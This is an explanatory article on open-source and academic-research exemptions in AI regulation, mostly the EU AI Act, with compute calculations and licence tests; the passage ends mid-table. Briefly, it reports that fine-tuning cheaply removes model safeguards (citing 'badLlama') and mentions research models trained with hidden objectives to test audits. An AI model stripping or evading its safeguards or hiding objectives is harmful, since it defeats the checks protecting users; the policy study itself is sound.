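# Open-source and academic research exemptions in AI licensing and approval rules

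## Licences, open weights and kinds of exemption

Exemptions for open-source AI and academic research free certain developers, or certain kinds of work, from legal duties that otherwise apply to anyone who trains or releases an advanced model. The European Union, the United States and China have all written or proposed such exemptions. Sponsors of the underlying rules worry that people will use the most capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or will lose control of them. Most of the rules suit a large company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it, but work badly for developers who publish their models for anyone to download and for researchers who sell nothing. How lawmakers treat these two groups often determines how much of the field a rule covers.

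### Licences and lighter rules

A licensing regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes three stages at which a government could require permission for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day): assembling the hardware, training the model and putting it into use. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Each licence could carry conditions, such as protection against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how such laws would fare in American courts, uses the term "approval regulation" for the same idea.

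A pre-release review is lighter than a licence. Government staff test the model before its public release, either because the law requires it or because the developer agrees. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told federal agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

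A notification duty requires the developer to tell an authority that a model exists or has crossed a threshold, but not to wait for an answer. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must report such a model within two weeks, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A transparency duty requires the developer to publish or hand over documents, such as a summary of the training data or an account of how it manages safety risks.

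Existing rules in Europe and the United States are mostly notification and transparency duties. The European Commission can evaluate a model, fine its developer and order a recall, but no developer needs its permission to release one. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

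Rules can be stricter in practice than as written. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary American review already works as a licence. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but these events do suggest that declining a voluntary review is risky for a developer.

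### What publishing the weights does

A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start as random values, and training adjusts them until the output is useful. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the model's architecture and the software to run it has a working copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send their requests there, and the developer can log or refuse requests, suspend accounts, fix a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending requests to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of material. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a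 general model retrained on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics to write in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. The paper puts the cost of doing so at less than $200 for a determined attacker and cites "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its original protections.

With only a model's weights and no training data, however, an outsider can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from scratch or move it to a different architecture. Nobel and colleagues judge that no engineer outside Meta could have built Llama 3 from the published Llama 2.

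Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close an open one. Copies remain on machines the developer cannot see, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control. Anthropic, which sells closed models, made the same point in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

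Governments can still limit access to a model after it is published. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could reach the sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out machines to run them. The largest open models also take substantial computing power and skill to run, as Tse and colleagues note, which limits the number of people who could misuse them. These obstacles make a model harder to get or use, but they do not remove copies that people already hold, so a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to find the danger before publication.

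### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more narrowly than common usage, which often applies the term to any downloadable model. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records.

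Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. According to the initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested existing models against the definition and found that Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute AI2, met it. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible licence terms, or both. The licence for a later model, Llama 3.2, illustrates such terms. Nobel and colleagues found that the model came with a list of forbidden uses and was closed to companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta granted them a separate licence.

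The wording of an exemption determines which models it covers. An exemption for models that are "open-source" by the Open Source Initiative's definition would cover a small group of research models, while one for open weights would also cover Llama and the leading Chinese models. The EU AI Act sets its own conditions, which fall somewhere between the two.

### Four ways to exempt

An exemption by actor applies to certain kinds of institution, such as universities. It is easy to administer, since a regulator can usually tell a university from a company. But it covers everything the institution does, and it excludes researchers who work alone or in industry.

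An exemption by activity covers a kind of work, regardless of who does it. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, which Open Future (2025) quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose AI model until their developers place them on the market. This exclusion applies equally to corporate laboratories and universities.

An exemption by form of release depends only on how the developer distributes the model. The clearest case is the White House's August 2026 framework for the voluntary review. It covers only closed models, according to people whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as familiar with the framework. A developer can therefore change whether such a rule applies to a model by distributing it differently, without changing what the model can do.

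A size-based exemption covers models or firms below a threshold for computing power, spending or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for applying the threshold to firms, so that the law covers large developers rather than particular models or uses.

### Training compute

Where the line is in computing power, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. Annexed to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is the standard estimate for large language models:

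C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute, P the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is a count of operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four further operations while the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text gives

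6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's line for systemic risk.

This form of the formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P stands for the active parameters, because the European Commission's general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, and idle parameters add no operations. If only 20 billion of the 200 billion parameters were active for each token, the estimate would drop to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the model would fall below the threshold.

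Some of the counting rules also make compute a less reliable measure of capability. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. It leaves out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when a smaller model learns from it, a technique called distillation, so a distilled model can be more capable than one would expect from its compute figure.

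### One developer under four exemptions

Suppose a university laboratory studies how language models learn chemistry by training the dense 200-billion-parameter model from the calculation above. A year later it publishes the weights. Some of its members then start a company, train an improved version, keep the new weights private and sell access. Each kind of exemption, applied alone, treats this history differently.

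| Exemption | Laboratory trains and studies the model | Laboratory publishes the weights | Company sells a closed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| By actor (universities) | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| By activity (research before release) | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| By form of release (open weights) | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| By size (under 10^25 FLOP) | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

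If the threshold in the last row were set in revenue instead of compute, the laboratory would be exempt throughout, and the company would be exempt until its sales passed the threshold. Publication ends the research exemption in the second row and begins the open-weights exemption in the third. A law with both exemptions would therefore leave the laboratory free of duties from its first experiment onwards, including when the public can first download the model. A laboratory that intends to publish its model has not yet done so during training, so a law that imposes duties at that stage must specify whether the intention is enough to qualify for the open-weights exemption.

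### The two claims and the three questions

Supporters argue that exemptions keep the market open to competitors, because only large companies can absorb the cost of strict rules. For this reason, the investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that would eliminate startups and open-source models as rivals, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and cede leadership in open models to other countries.

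Opponents hold that exemptions leave a gap in controls on catastrophic risk. They argue that a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer when anyone can download it, and that its developer can neither monitor it nor recall it. MacCarthy therefore wants the same review for open and closed models. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, though it welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those built by startups and academics.

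Testing either claim against a particular law requires knowing who is exempt, what they are exempt from, and what ends the exemption. Who is exempt depends on definitions, such as the one that separates open source from open weights. Many exemptions lift only some duties, and relief from paperwork is very different from relief from safety tests. An exemption may end when the model is released, when it grows past a size threshold or, in the EU, when the developer decides to charge for access.

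## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not require a licence for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and publish some information about them. For the most capable models, they must also notify the European Commission and manage the risks. The open-source exemption removes some of the documentation requirements. It does not reduce the safety duties, because those apply only to models with systemic risk, which are not eligible for the exemption.

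Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four clauses that favour open source. Articles 2(12) and 25(4) deal with AI systems and their components, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deal with general-purpose models. Under the Act, a language model's weights are a model, while a chatbot that runs on them is a system. A developer who publishes both has to check both sets of rules.

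### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 50 imposes transparency duties, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes in an August 2026 alert on its WSGR Data Advisor. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and the provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way.

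*The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". The exception does not cover systems that fall under Article 50, which include nearly every chatbot and image generator, so it does little for people who publish generative AI. It helps more with software such as spam filters, but the Act has few rules for such software.

Article 25(4) requires anyone who builds a high-risk system to sign written agreements with the suppliers of its parts, so that they provide the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open language model could therefore be exempt from the ordinary duty to inform downstream developers but still need a written agreement with a company that builds a hiring tool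 on the model. Such an agreement seems hard to arrange when anyone can download the model anonymously. The requirement is untested because the rules for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027.

### General-purpose models

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data takes about that much. Since models are presumed to pose systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP, the exemption for open models matters mainly for those trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

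To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. In its questions and answers, the European Commission explains which duties a qualifying developer is exempt from, and the table below shows them alongside the full list.

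| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere, Art. 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
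| Public summary of training data, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission, Art. 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |
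| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* prints the rules beside the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which give the reasons for the exemption. According to recital 102, open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. According to recital 104, the developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

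This reasoning applies to only part of what the exemption removes. The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and it includes the test results. Someone with the weights can run new tests but cannot recover the developer's results from the weights. The exemption from providing information to downstream developers, however, saves an open developer less work than the table suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, the public usage information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system, which is much of what a closed developer must give customers.

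### Systemic risk ends the exemption

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes this of any model above the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Recital 111 lists factors the Commission should consider, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools.

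The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before a model crosses the threshold, as soon as the developer learns that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before training begins and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. This duty applies even if the developer intends to publish the weights later. Recital 112 describes early notice as especially important for models planned for open release, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

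A developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and has to be managed. Under recital 104, openness is also not a sufficient reason for relief from the duties.

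For open models, most of the practical value of Article 55 comes from the work it requires before release. A developer can evaluate and attack-test an open model before publishing it as thoroughly as a closed one. Risk management, however, must continue throughout the model's life, and a developer who cannot see how people use the model will learn of many incidents only from the news or other people's reports. Protection against theft matters until publication and has little purpose afterwards.

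### Licences and payment

The European Commission published its interpretation of the exemption in July 2025, in the same guidelines that contain the compute formula. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must give anyone the right to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. If any of these rights is missing, the developer must meet the full set of duties.

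| Licence term or business practice | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Research-only or non-commercial use | Ends it |
| Ban on passing the model on | Ends it |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | Ends it |
| Separate commercial licence for particular uses | Ends it |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | Ends it |
| Access only through the developer's paid or advertising-funded site | Ends it |
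| Compulsory paid support, training or maintenance | Ends it |
| Collection of personal data as a condition of access | Ends it, unless strictly for the model's security |
| Credit to the original developer | None |
| Same or comparable terms for modified versions | None |
| Identity checks for safety or security | None, if they do not unfairly discriminate |
| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or rights | None, if proportionate and non-discriminatory |
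| Optional paid support or a premium version | None |

A university laboratory can easily lose the exemption by licensing a model only for non-commercial research, to stop companies from profiting from it. A company that uses an unrestricted licence can keep the exemption. The laboratory may still avoid the Act's duties, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

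The guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond those that secure attribution and comparable licence terms. A later one permits safety-oriented restrictions in areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that forbids weapons development would probably qualify for the exemption. It is harder to predict whether a licence would qualify if it has a long list of forbidden uses, some to protect public safety and others to protect the developer's reputation.

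The resulting definition is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it allows some bans on use and does not require the training code or detailed information about the data. *Open source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act for this "minimalist" definition, which guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies present models such as Llama as open while restricting their use. The guidelines address much of the complaint about licences, because they now list limits on user numbers, such as Llama's, as a ground for refusing the exemption. The complaint about data still holds, although the Act does require a public summary of the training data.

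The guidelines are more lenient about payment than the recital they interpret. Recital 103 excludes components that developers monetise, "including through the provision of technical support or other services" related to them. Read literally, that could exclude a company that gives away its weights and sells help with running them. Under the Commission's guidelines, paid support rules out the exemption only if the customer has to buy it or the model would not work without it. By the same logic, a company should be able to publish the weights and also sell access to the model on its own servers, as long as the download is free and complete. Many open-weight developers earn money this way, so a stricter reading by the Court of Justice would take the exemption away from most of the commercial developers that use it. Transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, do not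 count as monetisation.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two well-known models show how the compute threshold and the licence test work together. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula from the guidelines gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches Meta's own figure and is nearly four times the threshold. Even an estimate 30 percent lower, at the edge of the error that the Commission allows, would leave the model well above it. The law therefore presumes systemic risk, and no licence could restore the exemption. Meta's licence would fail in any case because of its limit of 700 million monthly users. Smaller models under the same licence stay below the threshold for systemic risk but still owe the authorities and downstream developers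 full documentation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation uses the active parameters:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above Llama's figure, so the classification depends on the rule that idle parameters do not count. A model of this design would exceed the threshold only after training on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used.

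DeepSeek's original licence for V3 allowed commercial use but prohibited certain uses, including all military ones, and it is unclear whether those restrictions would count as proportionate safety terms. In March 2025 the company published an updated version of the model under the MIT licence, a permissive licence whose main condition is that copies keep the copyright notice. That version meets the licence test. DeepSeek also sells access through its own service, but anyone can download the weights for free. On these facts, DeepSeek needs no technical file, documentation for downstream developers or representative in the EU. It does need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data, and the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk if it found the capabilities high enough.

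The exemption treats Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 very differently, although people can download both. Meta's Llama is in the stricter class because of the compute used to train it. DeepSeek-V3's efficient design kept its training compute low enough to exempt it from most of the paperwork and all of the safety duties. Compute is a poor guide to capability here, since DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B on many standard tests when it came out.

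### People who modify an open model

Thousands of people fine-tune open models and publish the results. The Act does not specify when fine-tuning makes someone the provider of a new model, so the European Commission proposed a rule of thumb. Anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

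Few people come anywhere near these amounts. Retraining all of Llama's parameters on one billion tokens, already a substantial job, takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

about one five-thousandth of the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Without DeepSeek's published figures, someone modifying DeepSeek-V3 would reach the lower limit after about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the limit that applies when those figures are available. Publishing parameter and token counts therefore makes downstream developers less likely to become providers themselves.

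Above the limit, anyone who modifies an ordinary model only has to document the change and the new data. Anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet the Article 55 duties, because the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities.

The compute criterion keeps the law from applying to hobbyists and small companies, as intended, but it is a poor measure of risk when a modification removes safeguards. The guidelines are meant to cover changes that significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and fine-tuning away a model's refusals can raise the risk considerably with very little computation. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative", so it could treat a dangerous modification that used little compute as a new model, though it has given no example of doing so.

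### How the exemption came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no open-source exemption and no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament added provisions on both in its June 2023 negotiating position. It exempted open-source components unless they were part of a high-risk or otherwise regulated system. But it imposed duties on "foundation models", then the term for large general-purpose models, even when developers released them under an open licence.

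Open-source organisations wanted more protection than the Act's drafts offered. In July 2023 EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and others published a joint paper that welcomed the Act's aims but warned that the drafts would create impractical barriers for contributors to open-source AI. They made five requests, including a clear definition of AI components and a guarantee that developing these components together and putting them in public repositories would not bring the developers under the Act. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that a large company with a compliance department might manage the proposed duties, but the independent developers and researchers who share thousands of open models could not. It wanted obligations to depend on a model's actual or intended use, and it distinguished models released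 in the course of a commercial activity from those that ordinary developers share.

The largest dispute came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French company that had begun publishing open-weight models that autumn, lobbied for lighter rules. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models, and authors' and publishers' organisations wanted developers to disclose their training data. The December 2023 compromise relieved open developers of documentation duties but still required every developer to have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk remained subject to all the duties.

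The Act grants less than the joint paper requested. Recital 103 provides only that putting components in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from them. It does not keep the developer outside the Act, and the Commission's guidelines list a first upload to a public repository as one way of placing a model on the market. The developer who uploads the model, rather than the repository's operator, becomes its provider. The final text keeps Stability AI's distinction between commercial and ordinary sharing in the test for monetisation, but there it determines who may use the exemption, not who owes the duties in the first place.

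### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 2(12) or the open-model provisions in Articles 51 to 55. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks amendments to the current text, shows none in that article. Article 25(4) has new wording but keeps its open-source clause, and suppliers or builders who breach that paragraph can now be fined.

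A new prohibition in Article 5 applies to open-source systems, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce such material. It also covers systems that produce it as a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

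For an open image generator, much will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Users can often delete a separate filter from software they run themselves, and the regulation does not specify whether that counts as one. Recital 12 suggests safeguards that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and detecting abuse. The first two affect the model's weights, so their effects remain in every copy, at least until someone retrains it, whereas abuse detection works only while the developer runs the service. The recital makes some allowance for this. When people get around a safeguard, the provider's correction has to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, for example as an open-source release.

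### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough. No formal measure against the developer of an open model appears to be public so far.

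Under the transition rules, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the WSGR Data Advisor. These models include Llama 3.1 405B and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The guidelines also do not require developers to retrain older models if they cannot undo past actions, provided they disclose and justify the gap in compliance.

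The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), opened on 31 July, lets companies that build on other people's models complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A company that builds on a qualifying open model has fewer grounds for complaint, because the developer does not have to give it documentation, but it can still report a developer whose licence or paid services do not in fact meet the exemption's conditions.

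The Act is harder to enforce against developers outside the EU. Such a developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact in addition to or instead of the developer (Article 54(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The developer of a qualifying open model doesn't have to appoint one, so the Office must deal directly with a developer who may have no staff or assets in Europe, which is when a representative would be most useful. Developers of open models with systemic risk must still appoint a representative, but a developer willing to ignore its other duties could ignore this one too.

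### Weights that people have already downloaded

The AI Office can examine an open model without the developer's help because anyone can download the weights. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request if the Office finds a problem: steps to comply with the Act, measures against a systemic risk, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The article does not limit recalls to models with systemic risk, so the Commission could also request the recall of an open model that qualifies for the exemption. A developer who refuses a request faces a fine under Article 101.

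The Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling published weights would mean. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market through the supply chain, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same definitions applied to weights, a developer could comply with a withdrawal by deleting the files from its own page, but it could not get back or disable the copies on other people's machines.

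The people who hold those copies have different obligations. A site that hosts only weights is probably not a "distributor" under the Act, since the definition covers only those who make AI systems available, though other EU law may apply. A company that builds the model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, and the authorities can restrict that product where the Act's rules for systems apply. The 2026 amendments strengthened this route by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and powers to inspect premises and order corrections. If a company publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot on them, the Office can act against the chatbot while the weights continue to circulate.

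Private users are the hardest to reach with a recall. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and Article 93 applies only to the model's provider. If the Commission recalled an open model, a person who had downloaded it for private use would have no duty under the Act to delete it.

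## The EU AI Act's research exemption

Two clauses in Article 2 exclude research from the EU AI Act entirely, including its safety duties, whereas the open-source exemption lifts some duties from a published model. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendments changed neither clause.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

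The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on purpose, so a purely scientific model can stay outside the Act for as long as people use it. Article 2(8) applies only until release, but until then it protects a company building a commercial product as fully as a university. The reasons for both exemptions, given in recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 25*), are that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development.

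Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The Act defines "putting into service" only for systems, although Article 2(6) also applies the phrase to models.

It is therefore unclear how Article 2(6) applies to general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that these models have their own research exemptions, including Article 3(63), which excludes research before release, and recital 109, which exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models. The recital is looser than Article 2(6), which requires a scientific purpose in both development and use.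 But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a recital cannot override an article.

### The "sole purpose" test

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, work through several medical cases. A university is exempt if it builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory. A hospital's research unit is not exempt if it builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and introduces it into routine care. A university that buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research is not exempt either, because the company did not develop it for science. The lack of an exemption matters less in this last case, because the company has to comply with the Act anyway.

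A system is harder to classify when its purpose changes during development. In another case from Meszaros and colleagues, developers start building a melanoma detector for patients, then drop the clinical aim and finish it as a research tool. Read strictly, Article 2(6) would not cover the detector, because science was not its only purpose throughout development, but Meszaros and colleagues consider the outcome unclear.

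A similar problem arises when academics build research tools on commercial language models, which were not developed solely for science. Commentators disagree about whether such a tool still qualifies for the exemption. Pistillo suggests that it might, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models" and the tool is a system separate from the model.

**Company laboratories.** Unlike New York's clause for universities, Article 2(6) applies regardless of who employs the researchers. A company laboratory can qualify if its work is scientific rather than "product-oriented". Recital 25 draws this distinction, but the Act does not define it. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research is done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research is done to develop a product and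 can extend to full-scale production.

For AI, this suggests asking about the scale and purpose of the work. Researchers sometimes train a model with a deliberate fault, such as a hidden objective, to see whether safety training or an audit reveals it. Pistillo would count this as scientific, even when a company does it, but would count work on using processors more efficiently as product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Pure science can be very large in scale, as with CERN's particle collider, and research not aimed at a product may still improve a company's next model.

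The distinction matters most for models that companies use internally. Article 2(8) covers work on a model, but not work that people do with it. According to Pistillo, a company that uses a new model to write code for its successor has arguably put a system into service, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. Article 2(6) would not exempt the company either if its aim is a better product. On this reading, the Act could apply to a frontier model before the public knows it exists. Pistillo treats the question as open, but it matters in practice because a model can be available internally for months before its release, as GPT-4 was at OpenAI for six months.

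The Act has no special rule for joint projects between universities and companies. Meszaros and colleagues note that some funders require a company partner even for research with no planned application, so the partner's presence alone should not disqualify a project from the exemption. A contract that gives the company commercial rights to the model would be stronger evidence of a purpose beyond research. Even then, Article 2(8) protects the development work until a partner releases the model or puts it to use.

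If a consortium places a general-purpose model on the market, its coordinator is usually the provider, according to a LexBlog summary of the Commission's guidelines. A university that coordinates a project could therefore have to meet the provider's obligations for a model that mainly benefits its industrial partner.

### Testing outside the laboratory

Real-world testing is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Wernick and Meding explain that the developer of a high-risk system must either meet the Act's conditions for such a trial or run it in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting that an authority supervises. The conditions include a written testing plan, participants' consent and official approval.

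The Act does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues illustrate the problem with a device that records conversations between patients and doctors in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory, where a diagnostic model makes predictions that no doctor sees. The model does not affect treatment, but this may well count as real-world testing because the developer is testing the model for its intended purpose on real patients. If the device were there only to check that the hardware and data transfer work, the project could remain in the development phase.

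### The life of a university model

Suppose a European university laboratory trains a general language model to study how such models learn chemistry. The model has 8 billion parameters, all active for every token, and the laboratory trains it on 4 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is just above the Commission's 10^23 line for general-purpose models and far below the line for systemic risk.

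| Step | Does the research exemption hold? | Duties that begin under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory tests | Yes | None |
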